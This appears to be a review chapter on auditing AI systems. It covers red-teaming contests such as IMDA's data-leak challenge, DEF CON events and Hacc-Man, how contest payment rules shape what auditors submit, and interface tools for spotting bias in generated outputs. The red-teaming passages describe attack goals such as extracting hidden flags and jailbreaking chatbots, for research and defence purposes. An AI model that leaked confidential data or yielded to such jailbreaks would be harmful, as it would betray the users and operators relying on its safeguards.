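The 2026 challenge tested whether AI applications would leak confidential data. The organisers hid a "flag", a piece of secret text, in each of seven simulated applications, and participants from 14 countries attacked all seven in English and again in a regional language. The platform gave points only for the exact text, which removed the need for human judgement. Everyone found at least one flag in each language, but only six people found all of them. IMDA sorted the attacks into four types. Three succeeded more often in the regional languages, one of them by only one percentage point.

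Whether a participant has found a flag is not open to dispute, and each person could claim a flag only once, so nobody could accumulate points by repeating a trick. But participants could score only for leaks that the organisers had planned for. They also had good reason to start with the easy challenges, since an easy one was worth up to 450 points and a hard one at most 500.

Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge for image models that began in 2023, asked for prompts that look harmless but produce unsafe pictures. This excluded easy successes such as getting a violent picture by plainly asking for one. It also brings the search closer to what might happen to an unsuspecting user, but someone has to judge both the prompt and the picture.

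### Red-teaming for fun

Many people red-team without pay. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were red-teaming in the weeks after ChatGPT came out. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and some did it because they worried about what the models might do. Most of the non-professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on a single attack, compared with a few minutes per challenge at DEF CON 2023.

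Having a goal seemed to help. One interviewee said that much of the problem was knowing what to do with a model, but that with an actual goal, "I'm full of ideas". Some played games with a fixed target, such as getting the model to recommend cannibalism. The absurdity of these targets is part of the fun, and players can see at once whether an attempt has worked.

People who post their results online also get attention. 100,000 people saw one interviewee's post. That attention can work much like a scoring rule, because a shocking or funny output makes a better screenshot than a slight difference between two sets of job advice. Several interviewees doubted that the offensive outputs that drew the most press coverage were the most harmful.

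The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions, many of whom worked in technology. They approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. This group's motives may differ from those of people who sign up for a paid audit.

Valentim, Falk and Inie (2024) built *Hacc-Man*, an arcade game that lets a wider public try to make chatbots fail. A player picks one of six chatbots, each with a set goal, such as getting the children's storyteller to swear or the car dealer to offer a free car. The designers stored acceptable answers in advance, and the game declares a win when the chatbot produces one of them.

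Automatic checking makes the game quick and gives players a clear result, but it narrows what counts as a failure. A player who gets the storyteller to tell a frightening or demeaning story does not win unless it swears. In another challenge, the player has to persuade a recruiting assistant that they are the only candidate worth considering. An assistant that quietly rated women lower would be a much more serious problem for an employer, but the game would not detect it. This hardly matters if the game is used to teach people that chatbots can fail, but it would matter if a company used the players' wins as its list of risks. Valentim and colleagues describe the design and give no results from players, so it is unclear how much the fixed targets influence what people try.

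### Pay, prizes and quick failures

An organiser can pay auditors by the hour, pay them for each accepted finding, or award prizes for the best findings. Hourly pay doesn't reward auditors for favouring failures that are quick to find, but it also gives them no financial reason to keep looking once they are bored. Prizes give little reason for extra effort to people who don't think they can win. At DEF CON 2023, the top three of 2,244 participants each won a graphics card worth about $4,500. A Stanford computer science student specialising in AI came first.

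A prize contest can also become a race. Gray Swan, which runs contests for skilled red-teamers, held a challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute and ranked entrants by the number of different successful attacks, then by speed. The top five tied at 924, probably because each had found everything the contest counted, so speed alone decided who got $2,000 and who got $1,000.

Payment per finding creates the clearest incentive to look for easy failures. An auditor's expected hourly earnings are

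(chance of acceptance × payment) ÷ hours needed.

Suppose an auditor needs five minutes to find an obvious failure and an hour to find a subtle one, and judges accept 90% of the obvious failures and half of the subtle ones. If each accepted failure pays $50, the auditor can expect to earn $540 an hour from obvious failures and $25 from subtle ones. The organiser would have to pay $1,080 for each accepted subtle failure to match the hourly earnings from obvious ones. Limiting payments for obvious failures would be cheaper.

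At DEF CON 2024, participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the 2023 event had concentrated on single prompts that produced bad outputs, while the 2024 event focused on reporting flaws properly. At first, the organisers told participants little more than that a report had to be important, well supported and inconsistent with the model's documentation. They wanted reports of systematic flaws, but many participants submitted single prompts that had got past the safeguards.

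During the first day, the judges introduced two levels of payment, $50 for a single interesting prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. According to McGregor and colleagues, the small bounty kept people motivated but "opened the floodgates" to attacks that participants could mass-produce. The judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks at the end of that day.

One participant, a security engineer, had relied heavily on jailbreaks and was frustrated by the change. After several talks with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. The other $350 of his $2,350 in earnings is equivalent to seven small bounties. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without those early payments, so they recommend keeping small rewards but limiting them.

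CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* gives another prizewinner's account of the same change. This participant also began with a jailbreak, which earned a bounty. After the rules changed, a conversation with an organiser gave the participant the idea of looking for uses that the documentation wrongly implied were safe. The participant asked OLMo about laws that did not exist, and it described them in detail. The judges asked for 20 different prompts instead of eight. The finished report won the prize for best single submission and led the developers to add a documentation warning about professional advice.

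This is evidence that payment rules affect what people submit, but it is limited. The judges changed the rules for everyone at once, so no group was still working under the old ones. Participants were also gaining experience and getting personal advice, and both of the detailed accounts concern people who did well. The small bounty did not create the interest in jailbreaks either. The security engineer was already submitting them before it existed, and McGregor and colleagues attribute the general interest in getting round safeguards to the kind of people who attend DEF CON. The bounty seems to have paid people for something they were already doing. A firmer test would randomly assign auditors to different payment rules and compare what they find.

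Judges have their own reasons to prefer simple failures. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that the 2023 event had seven judges. If each submission went to one judge, each had 386 to assess, which leaves little time to consider whether a story is subtly demeaning. In 2024 there were only 200 reports, but McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review, and they sent most back at the first stage.

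The judges in 2024 also began requiring submissions in English, because they had trouble grading samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean. That was understandable in a two-day event, but it excluded failures in other languages, which made up most of what the experts found in Singapore three months later.

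## Designing the view of outputs: comparing, masking and filtering

Recruitment, instructions and pay affect where auditors look, but auditors also have to notice when an output is wrong, and that may depend on what else is on the screen. In the experiment that tested this most directly, people looked for gender bias in the same set of pictures using different interfaces.

### Masking and filtering

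Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 60 people to audit an image-captioning model, which writes a short description of a picture. Each person used one of three interfaces. The baseline supported the stages of sensemaking, from looking at captions to organising evidence. The second added a masking tool, and the third added a filtering tool.

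The masking tool lets an auditor cover part of a picture, and the model then writes a new caption for what is still visible. Suppose the model describes a woman in a white coat as a nurse. The auditor could cover her face and read the new caption, then uncover her face and cover her stethoscope. Everything else in the picture stays the same, so the auditor can test what leads the model to write "nurse".

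The filtering tool lets an auditor search the captions for a word and see only the pictures whose captions contain it. An auditor might compare all the captions that mention a woman with all those that mention a man, and find more about clothes in the first group. This is evidence of a pattern across many pictures, but it doesn't explain the cause.

The tools led people to find different kinds of bias. Participants who used the masking tool tested in detail how particular visual cues and the surrounding scene affected a caption, while those who used the filtering tool found broader differences in the language the model used for men and women. The tools also influenced how people became confident in their interpretations, as Mohammadzadeh reports in *Construction of Model Behavior by Novices through Interaction with Machine Learning*.

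The experiment is good evidence that an interface can change which failures people see, because everyone worked from the same pictures and the uneven language was there for the masking group to find too. Still, the result was partly inevitable, since only people who can cover part of a picture can report what happens when they do.

It is weaker evidence of the effect's size. If the three groups were equal, each had 20 people. Suppose eight people in one group and three in another reported a particular bias. The gap would be 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14 points (√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.14), so chance could explain it.

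The choice of pictures also limits the result. According to CHI 2026 map's *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, a review that quotes the paper, the researchers selected all 80 in advance for gender bias in occupational settings, so participants could not have found much about race, age or disability with either tool. Participants also knew which kind of bias to look for, and it was common in the pictures, so the experiment cannot show how many false alarms each tool would cause with a fairer model.

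### How each tool can mislead

Mohammadzadeh later built a related masking tool and used it on her own photographs. In *Designing for Friction* (2026), she describes a picture of herself in a lift with a gender-fluid friend. The first caption misgendered the friend and gave Mohammadzadeh little prominence. As she masked more of her friend, the captions shifted towards "woman taking a selfie". She concluded that the misgendering had drawn the caption's focus towards her friend and away from herself.

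The captions fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that covering the friend left only one person to describe. If she had covered herself instead, she would have seen how the model described her friend alone. Covering only the friend's hair or clothes might have shown what led to the wrong gender.

A covered patch can also affect a caption just because it looks odd. An auditor who covers a stethoscope should therefore cover an equal area of wall in a separate test. If the caption changes in both tests, the change may have nothing to do with the stethoscope. An auditor may also wrongly rule out two details that would each be enough to produce "nurse", because covering either one alone leaves the caption unchanged.

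Filtering outputs by keyword can hide the errors an auditor is looking for. Suppose a set of pictures shows ten male and ten female doctors, and the model calls all the men "doctor" but only four of the women, describing the other six as "a woman in a white coat". Searching the captions for "doctor" returns 14 pictures, all correctly captioned, and leaves out the six failures because their captions don't contain that word. To find them, the auditor has to search for "woman" as well, or look through the pictures without a filter.

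The mix of pictures also matters. If the women in a set are mostly cooking and the men are mostly driving, even an accurate model will describe them in different words. An auditor has to compare women and men doing similar things before blaming the model for the difference.

Auditors can filter by word here because the model outputs text. Generated images have no words to search, but *Vipera* (2025) gives auditors a scene graph, a diagram of what the images contain.

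### Why contrast helps people notice

Both tools work by letting people compare one output with another. Variation theory, from education research, may explain why this helps. According to Marton and Pang's *On Some Necessary Conditions of Learning*, people become aware of one aspect of a thing only when that aspect varies while others stay the same. For example, nobody could notice colour if everything were the same colour.

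Åkerlind (2025), in *Phenomenography and variation theory*, sets out the argument that a learner has to be aware of certain critical aspects of something to understand it. To become aware of an aspect, the learner has to experience variation in it, and some patterns of variation work better than others. Marton and Pang tested the idea in an experiment built into a computer game, and the results supported it.

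The theory suggests that an auditor should change one thing at a time. Eight pictures of "a lawyer in an office" may look ordinary. If a second set for "a lawyer from Nigeria in an office" has shabbier furniture, the auditor may notice the furniture for the first time. Comparing the lawyers with pictures of a beach party would be much less useful, because nearly everything would differ.

Auditors can also compare outputs with their own experience. An auditor who grew up with round dinner tables can notice that every table in a set of pictures is long, even though the pictures show no variation. This may be part of the reason why lived experience helps people recognise failures. People without that experience depend more on the interface to supply the comparison.

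A comparison also has to be easy to see. In an experiment described in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), people labelled examples to teach a model. One version of the tool offered them contrasting examples, built on variation theory, that called for different labels, but this did not significantly change labelling time. People worked more efficiently when the tool also made the differences between matching parts of the examples stand out. The experiment measured speed in a different task, so it does not prove that auditors would find more failures this way, but it suggests that placing two long answers side by side may not be enough.

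Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, tried several ways of making such differences visible. Their interface could highlight words that appeared in only one answer, or grey out repeated passages so that readers could focus on what differed. Participants made comparisons they had previously considered too difficult.

### Two prompts or several models

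An auditor can compare one model's outputs for two prompts, as in the comparison view that Deng and colleagues built into WeAudit. This suits questions about unequal treatment, because the auditor can change one word, such as a nationality, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. An auditor can also give several models the same prompt to see whether only one of them has a fault.

MIRAGE, a web tool for auditing image models, takes the second approach. Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues reported on five users in *MIRAGE* (2025) and later on 15 in *Seeing Twice* (2025). The same remarks appear in both papers, so the five users seem to be among the 15, and the papers are best treated as one study.

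Each participant began with the prompt "a fancy dinner party" and then wrote two prompts based on their own experience. While the models generated the pictures, participants explained why they had chosen the prompt and what they expected to see. They then gave their opinion of eight pictures from one model. Next, they saw eight pictures from each of four models, including the first, and described anything they had missed.

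One participant asked for "An intern working in the city of Pittsburgh" and at first noticed only that all the workers were outdoors. After seeing the other models' pictures, they saw that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes, while lighter-skinned workers wore office clothes and carried keyboards and notebooks. Other participants found age biases or consistent colour schemes that they had missed in the first set.

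Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues had no control group, and participants always saw the single model first. By the time they saw the full grid, they had spent longer on the task and had four times as many pictures to look at. If a fault appears in one picture in ten, the chance that none of the pictures shows it falls from 43% with eight pictures to 3% with 32 (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). The extra pictures might therefore account for much of the apparent benefit of comparing models. A fairer test would give one group 32 pictures from a single model and another group eight from each of four models. The researchers call for controlled experiments.

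In the dinner party example, participants noticed that all the tables were long and rectangular, in a more Western style, and contrasted them with the round tables common in Asian cultures. Differences between the models cannot have revealed this, because the tables were all alike, so the participants must have supplied the contrast themselves. When several models share a fault, perhaps because they trained on similar pictures, seeing their outputs together may even make the fault look normal.

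#### From single pictures to general impressions

Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues report that most participants moved from examining individual pictures to looking for general patterns once they saw all four models, although the paper names only four who described this change. One said they became "less likely to look at individual images". Looking for patterns helps people find a stereotype that runs through a whole set, but it could also make them miss a single plainly offensive picture.

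Participants also formed ideas of each model's "personality", calling one cartoonish and another colourful. Such impressions can help an auditor predict what a model will do next, but they can also come from chance. Suppose four identical models each have a 50% chance of showing a woman whenever they draw a lawyer. If each produces eight pictures, there is a 59% chance that some pair of models will differ by at least three women. An auditor could easily conclude that one of these identical models is fairer than another. *Beyond One Output* (2026) similarly argues that interfaces for language models should show how a prompt changes the whole range of outputs, not just a single sample.

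Comparison can lower an auditor's standards as well. One participant "had not noticed how good the first model was" until the others appeared. The comment was about quality, but a biased model could also look better next to three worse ones.

Bilingual participants found that English prompts produced more accurate pictures than Portuguese or Chinese ones. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues say that people often overlook this difference when they use a single model. But the relevant comparison is between languages, so an auditor could make it with one model by entering the same prompt in two languages.

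### Showing people what a stereotype looks like

A comparison helps little if the auditor sees the difference but doesn't know why it matters. An interface can explain why. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with 103 people in the United States, 35 of whom were disabled.

The first was an education page that explained, with examples, four groups of stereotypes: pictures that invite pity, make disabled people look superhuman or extreme, centre on hospitals or death, or get equipment such as wheelchairs wrong. The second was feedback from an AI model, which checked each picture for the same stereotypes and wrote a sentence or two about any it found.

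Participants imagined that they were preparing a presentation about people with disabilities. They rated ten AI-generated pictures on how well each represented the person and how likely they would be to use it. Eight of the pictures contained a stereotype. Participants then received the education page, the AI feedback, both or neither. Everyone read a warning that AI makes mistakes and rated the same pictures again, with their first answers in view.

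The education page made people less willing to use the stereotyped pictures. On a seven-point scale, their average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.2 with the page alone and from 4.2 to 3.6 with the page and the AI feedback together. Two people lowered their rating from 7 to 1 for a picture of a blind person wearing a blindfold. The AI feedback had no significant effect.

Ratings of how well the pictures represented disabled people also fell after the education page, but chance could explain that drop (p = 0.06). The two results are too close to conclude that the page changed whether people would use the pictures but not what they thought of them.

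It is unclear whether people learned to recognise stereotypes or became wary of every picture. Their ratings of pictures without stereotypes did not clearly change, which is some evidence that they learned to recognise stereotypes. But each participant saw only two of those pictures, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the one for pictures with stereotypes. People who had just read about stereotypes may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

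#### Side effects

The education page made people less confident in their judgement. Mack and colleagues suggest that participants had been confident because they did not know how complicated the subject was. If so, the drop is a good sign, and an organisation would be misled if it judged an auditing tool by its users' confidence.

The AI feedback caused a more serious problem. The researchers judged that 40 of the study's 50 pictures contained at least one stereotype, and the AI found none in 17 of those 40, or about 43%. Mack and colleagues report the rate as 34% because they divide by all 50 pictures. The AI also wrongly flagged two of the other ten. When the feedback was wrong, participants changed their answers to agree with it more than half the time. One raised the rating of a stereotyped picture because the AI had found nothing wrong, while remarking that AI can make mistakes. This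 is over-reliance, although the figure for false alarms comes from only two pictures.

Some people recognised a stereotype and still wanted to use the picture. Many thought the person in it had to "look" disabled, and a few wanted to see suffering or dependence. Willingness to use a picture therefore depends both on whether people see a stereotype and on whether they object to it, so an auditing interface would do better to have a separate question for each.

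The list of stereotypes had gaps too. The researchers had classed a picture of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder as free of stereotypes, but a therapist objected that it reduced the condition to being a "neat freak". The therapist recognised the stereotype from professional knowledge, while someone relying on the list would have had no reason to question the picture.

Mack and colleagues also watched ten people generate pictures with both aids available. One woman had learned from a blind client that blind people put a finger inside a glass to feel when it is full. She tried five times to generate a picture of this, failed, and said "maybe it's not a thing". The model's failure had made her doubt something she knew, and in an audit she might have dropped a genuine finding as a result.

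### Making people stop and act

Unlike most software designers, who try to remove effort, some auditing researchers add deliberate friction by making people do something before they see the next output. Mohammadzadeh explains that the caption in her masking tool changes only when the user changes the picture, so the user cannot keep asking for new captions and accept one that sounds better. MIRAGE's question about what people expect to see is a milder example. An auditor who has written "people of all ages" will find it harder to overlook eight young faces.

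Designers have tried many other obstacles. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes programming tools that make users explain or predict what AI-written code does, and a writing tool that submits short prompts more slowly.

The best evidence in favour of friction comes from research on AI advice. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance, for instance by making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that in earlier experiments such steps reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice did, at least in single decisions. Auditors are in a slightly different position because they are judging the output itself, not receiving advice on how to judge it, but they run much the same risk of accepting something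 plausible without looking closely.

The effect is not dependable, however. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people a designer most wants to slow down.

Volunteers can leave an audit if they find it unpleasant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the steps that best reduced over-reliance in earlier research were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Too much disruption can increase cognitive load and make people perform worse. Mohammadzadeh acknowledges that her tool is slow and may annoy anyone who wants a quick answer, and that working with personal photographs can be emotionally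 heavy.

Friction also reduces the number of probes. In a 20-minute session, an auditor who spends 30 seconds on each probe can try 40, but only about 27 if an extra step adds 15 seconds to each. To find as many failures as before, the auditor has to notice 1.5 times as many per probe, for example 30% of those that appear instead of 20%. Friction might help people notice that many more subtle stereotypes, but it is unlikely to make as much difference with obviously violent pictures, which people would notice anyway.

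Writing down an expectation also risks strengthening users' tendency to find the bias they expect, a habit that DeVos and colleagues saw in their image-search study. It would be safer to also ask users what result would prove the expectation wrong.

It therefore makes more sense to add friction at particular points than to every probe. An interface could let auditors explore quickly but require a second batch of outputs or a masked control before they report a pattern, because a mistake matters most at that point. None of these studies compared the two arrangements, so this remains a design suggestion.

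### Choosing a view

The table combines the results above with inferences from how each view works. Several entries in the last column are untested predictions.

| View | Failures it helps expose | Failures it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| One set of outputs at a time | A single output that is plainly harmful | Unequal treatment that only a comparison would reveal |
| Two prompts, one model | Worse results for one group or language than for another | Faults that affect both prompts equally |
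| One prompt, several models | Faults peculiar to one model | Faults that all the models share; one bad picture in a crowded grid |
| Masking part of an input | A visual detail that triggers a wrong or stereotyped description | Patterns across many pictures; errors that any one of several details can trigger |
| Filtering outputs by word | Different language for different groups | Cases where the model left out the word searched for |
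| A page of known stereotypes | Familiar stereotypes that the auditor did not know about | Harms missing from the page |
| Writing down an expectation first | Outputs that differ from what the auditor expected | Stereotypes that the auditor also takes for granted |

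## Surveying large sets of outputs, and the mental effort it takes

An auditor who compares two sets of eight pictures may notice a difference, but eight is too few to measure it. Suppose an image model draws men in 80% of its pictures of surgeons and 60% of its pictures of dentists. With eight pictures of each, the gap of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 22 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 8 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 8) ≈ 0.22), so the auditor could easily see no gap, or one in the wrong direction. With 100 pictures of each, the standard error falls to about 6 points, but hardly anyone can look carefully at 200 pictures for every question they have.

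Researchers have tried two ways round this. In one, the auditor judges a few outputs and software predicts their judgement of the rest. The other summarises a large set so that the auditor can see patterns without studying every output.

### Why a few outputs mislead

Some patterns are invisible in any single output. *Beyond One Output* gives the example of asking a language model for a short biography of a made-up historical figure. Each biography looks reasonable on its own, but most are about someone called Elara.

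The 13 researchers interviewed for that paper often looked at five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt. One of them wanted to see rarer behaviour, so she recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand.

Reading more outputs helps only if people can take them in. Gero and colleagues interviewed eight people who build or study systems based on language models, and all eight inspected outputs by hand. One start-up founder printed a thousand outputs and read them all. Gero and colleagues warn that when many texts are similar, the differences that matter may still be "hidden in plain sight".

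People also notice some patterns more reliably than others. In an experiment from *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), participants saw ten random images for each prompt and rated whether they were biased. The analysis covers only prompts with at least two societal biases, such as gender or race, because people did not notice other kinds very reliably. Ten images may be enough to reveal a pattern the viewer half expects, such as every surgeon being a man, but they are less likely to reveal one that nobody is looking for, such as every family having a large garden.

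### Predicting an auditor's judgements: IndieLabel

IndieLabel is a web tool that lets a user audit a system's decisions on thousands of comments after rating about 20 of them. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) tested it on Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers use the scores to send comments to human moderators or to reject them automatically.

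IndieLabel uses the auditor's opinion as the reference and looks for places where the classifier's output differs from it. This makes sense because people disagree about what is toxic, so a classifier with one standard for everybody is bound to be wrong for some people. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people, in which LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

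Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how an audit works:

1. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the full range, with extra comments near the boundary between toxic and non-toxic.
2. The software predicts how the auditor would rate the other comments. It uses collaborative filtering, a technique also common in film recommendations, which predicts one person's ratings from those of people with similar opinions. Perspective's training data includes separate ratings from many people, and the software learns from these. The step takes about 30 seconds.
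3. The auditor picks a topic from a menu or defines one by typing in some words. A chart shows where Perspective's scores agree with the auditor's predicted ratings and where they differ.
4. The auditor reads comments on which they differ and forms a hypothesis, for instance that Perspective is too harsh on comments that mention race. The auditor can then test it on other topics.
5. The auditor selects examples, explains what is wrong with them and puts them in a report for the developer.

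An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

#### What the auditors found

Lam and colleagues recruited 17 people without technical training. Working independently, the participants found problems that experts had already documented and reported others that experts had paid little attention to. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate speech, and it flagged slurs that the groups they once targeted have reclaimed.

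Participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. The developer has to choose between these positions, because further testing won't settle the matter.

Seventeen participants are enough to show that non-experts can carry out a large audit with this kind of help. The problems they rediscovered are the more convincing evidence, because earlier audits had independently confirmed them.

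#### When the prediction is wrong

A disagreement on the chart may be a mistake by the software that predicts the auditor's opinion. Suppose an auditor would really disagree with Perspective on 5% of 5,000 comments, and the software gets the auditor's opinion wrong 10% of the time. If each comment is rated either toxic or not toxic, the chart will show 225 real disagreements and 475 false ones, so less than a third of the disagreements shown will be real.

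The auditor can remove the false ones by reading the comments, which is why the fourth step matters. But reading the comments won't recover the 25 real disagreements missing from the chart.

Collaborative filtering is also likely to work worst for an auditor whose opinions are unlike any in the training data. That could be a member of a small community who knows something the other raters did not, and whose opinion the audit particularly needs. The auditor can improve the predictions by rating more comments, but then the tool saves less effort.

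#### Why it does not transfer easily to generative models

IndieLabel depends on a large set of comments that many people have already rated, and on a single question about each one. A generative model's outputs are new, so nobody has rated them, and a picture can be harmful in several unrelated ways. An organisation could generate thousands of pictures and pay people to rate them, but this would be expensive, and the ratings might be of little use for judging the next version of the model. According to Stanford HAI, Lam suggests two other uses, ranking social media feeds and rating job applicants, and in both a system scores material that already exists.

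*MonitrLLM* (2026), a community system for evaluating language models, draws on end-user audits but collects people's own accounts of what they wanted from a model and whether they got it. This avoids prediction errors, though each account covers only that person's own conversations.

In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues describe a public version of IndieLabel that sends reports to a database of AI flaws. This version lets users audit Perspective, which will shut down after 31 December 2026 according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so IndieLabel will soon need a new system to audit.

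### Summarising many outputs

Summaries need no earlier ratings, so they suit generative models better. *Beyond One Output* tested a text summary tool called GROVE, which merges many answers to a prompt into one diagram. Words that several answers share appear once, and each answer is a line through its words. If most of the biographies are about Elara, most of the lines pass through that name.

In three experiments, crowdworkers used both the diagram and a plain list of the same answers.

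| Task | People analysed | More accurate view | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two sets of answers is more varied | 36 | Diagram | 12 percentage points |
| Answering questions about one set of 20 answers | 26 | List | 6 percentage points |
| Finding specific differences between two sets | 40 | List | 10 percentage points |

In all three experiments, participants thought the diagram helped them better understand the range of answers, although it made them less accurate in two. Their opinions are therefore a poor guide to which view an auditor should use. The results leave out people who ran out of time with one of the views, including 18 of the 44 participants in the second experiment.

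An auditor would do best to have both the diagram and the list. The diagram can show that a set of answers is suspiciously uniform, and the list is better for checking the content of the answers.

#### Vipera's scene graph

*Vipera* applies the same idea to pictures. Its scene graph shows the objects in a set of pictures as a tree, and the auditor can attach the features they want to check to it.

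Suppose an auditor asks for 15 pictures of a doctor. The software picks four at random, and an AI model lists the main contents of each under "foreground" and "background". The software then merges the four lists and randomly keeps at most five of the lowest-level items. The auditor might see "doctor" and "nurse" listed under "foreground", and "office" and "medical equipment" under "background".

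The auditor can then add a criterion, such as the doctor's gender, and specify the possible answers. Another AI model labels every picture, and a bar chart of the results appears in the tree. Pointing at a bar highlights the pictures in that group, so the auditor can look at them again.

The initial tree is based on only four sampled pictures, so it can miss less common objects, which is the weakness the system is supposed to overcome. An object that appears in one picture in ten has a 66% chance of being absent from all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and even if one of them shows it, the software may drop it when shortening the tree. The bar charts cover all the pictures, but only for criteria that someone has added.

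An earlier prototype analysed all 30 pictures in a set and drew larger circles for more common objects. All five people who tried it found the circles helpful for spotting rare objects, but three said the crowded diagram took too long to go through. The newer tree is easier to read but more likely to leave out rare objects.

Vipera's AI suggestions are meant to help auditors find criteria they have not thought of. The software highlights two pictures that differ and proposes the difference as a criterion, such as whether the doctor has a stethoscope. It also suggests new prompts that replace a word or phrase, such as "doctor" with "nurse". If the auditor accepts a new prompt, the software generates the pictures and applies the existing criteria to them, so the auditor can compare doctors with nurses in the charts.

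### Did Vipera reduce mental effort?

The researchers tested four versions of Vipera with 24 people. The basic version had neither the scene graph nor the AI suggestions, two versions each had one of these aids, and the full version had both. Even the basic version labelled pictures automatically and drew charts, so the study doesn't show how Vipera compares with looking at pictures unaided.

All 24 participants used the basic version first and the full version last. In between, twelve used the version with the scene graph and the other twelve used the one with AI suggestions. They had 15 minutes with each version to learn as much as they could about Stable Diffusion XL, an image model. After the last session, they filled in NASA-TLX, the standard workload questionnaire, for each version they had used.

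The table gives the main results. Testing many questionnaire items makes it more likely that at least one will appear to change by chance, so the researchers adjusted their p-values upwards. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Compared with the basic version | People | Item | Change | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 24 | Own performance | Better | 0.040 |
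| Full version | 24 | Mental demand | Lower | 0.051 |
| Full version | 24 | Physical demand | Lower | 0.076 |
| AI suggestions only | 12 | Mental demand | Lower | 0.002 |
| Scene graph only | 12 | Own performance | Better | 0.070 |

The results in *Vipera* do not support its introduction's claim that combining the aids led to "reduced cognitive load compared to three ablated versions" (versions with a part removed). Mental demand was lower with the full version than with the basic version, but not significantly, and the paper reports no significant reduction from the version with AI suggestions alone.

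AI suggestions had a much clearer effect without the scene graph. For mental demand, the standardised change, which is the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of people, was about 1.5 with AI suggestions alone (5.063 / √12) and 0.4 with the full version (2.055 / √24). The scene graph may have cancelled some of the benefit, although people could also have been tired by the time they reached the full version.

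Other findings also suggest that the scene graph took effort to use. The median rating for mental demand was slightly higher with the graph alone than with either the basic or the full version. Some participants found it showed too much information or was hard to learn, and two felt pressured by it. Others said it helped them think systematically. One, who was used to treating a picture as a whole, began to consider its separate parts.

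#### How firm the figures are

Even the improvement in self-rated performance is statistically weak. The published p-values correspond to one-sided tests, which count only a change in the expected direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, the corrected p-value for this improvement would be about 0.08, which is not significant. The drop in mental demand with AI suggestions alone would still be significant, at about 0.004.

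The corrected p-value of 0.051 for mental demand also seems too low. Under the Holm–Bonferroni correction that the researchers used, a result with a higher p-value before correction cannot have a lower one afterwards. The uncorrected values were 0.0257 for mental demand and 0.0254 for physical demand, so the corrected value for mental demand should be at least 0.076. The full version's effect on mental demand is therefore further from statistical significance than reported.

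Everyone used the basic version first and the full version last. Practice could have made the later sessions easier, while tiredness or a shortage of new things to find could have made them harder. The researchers kept the order fixed because people who had already used the full version might judge the basic one by what it lacked. But participants gave all their ratings at the end, after using every version, so they could have made that comparison anyway.

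Comparing the two groups partly checks for the effect of practice. If practice alone had made the second session less demanding, the people who used the scene graph in that session should have found it less demanding too, but their median rating went up slightly. AI suggestions were therefore probably easier to work with than the scene graph, though with only 12 people in each group it is hard to say how much easier.

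The participants were also unlike the general public. Twenty were students at the researchers' institution, nine of them doctoral students, and the other four were expert auditors. All were in their twenties. If some of them found the scene graph hard to learn, people with less technical experience would probably find it harder.

#### More exploration, fewer bookmarks

With AI suggestions, participants used more prompts, pictures and criteria, but the AI wrote many of the prompts and criteria. In the version with suggestions alone, it wrote 87% of the criteria and 62% of the prompts. In the full version, it wrote 78% and 51%. The number of criteria is therefore an imperfect measure of coverage, because it partly reflects how often people accepted a suggestion.

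Participants could also bookmark charts and pictures as evidence for their reports. They saved an average of 1.2 bookmarks per prompt with both the basic version and the scene graph, 0.9 with AI suggestions and 0.8 with the full version. The total number of bookmarks also fell, so the extra prompts were not the only cause of the drop. The order of the sessions doesn't fully explain the drop either, because people who used the scene graph in their second session still saved 1.2 per prompt.

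The researchers think that people with AI suggestions spent more effort exploring and less documenting. That is plausible, since someone can learn something without bookmarking a picture. But bookmarks are the study's closest thing to a count of findings, and they went down while people's ratings of their own performance went up.

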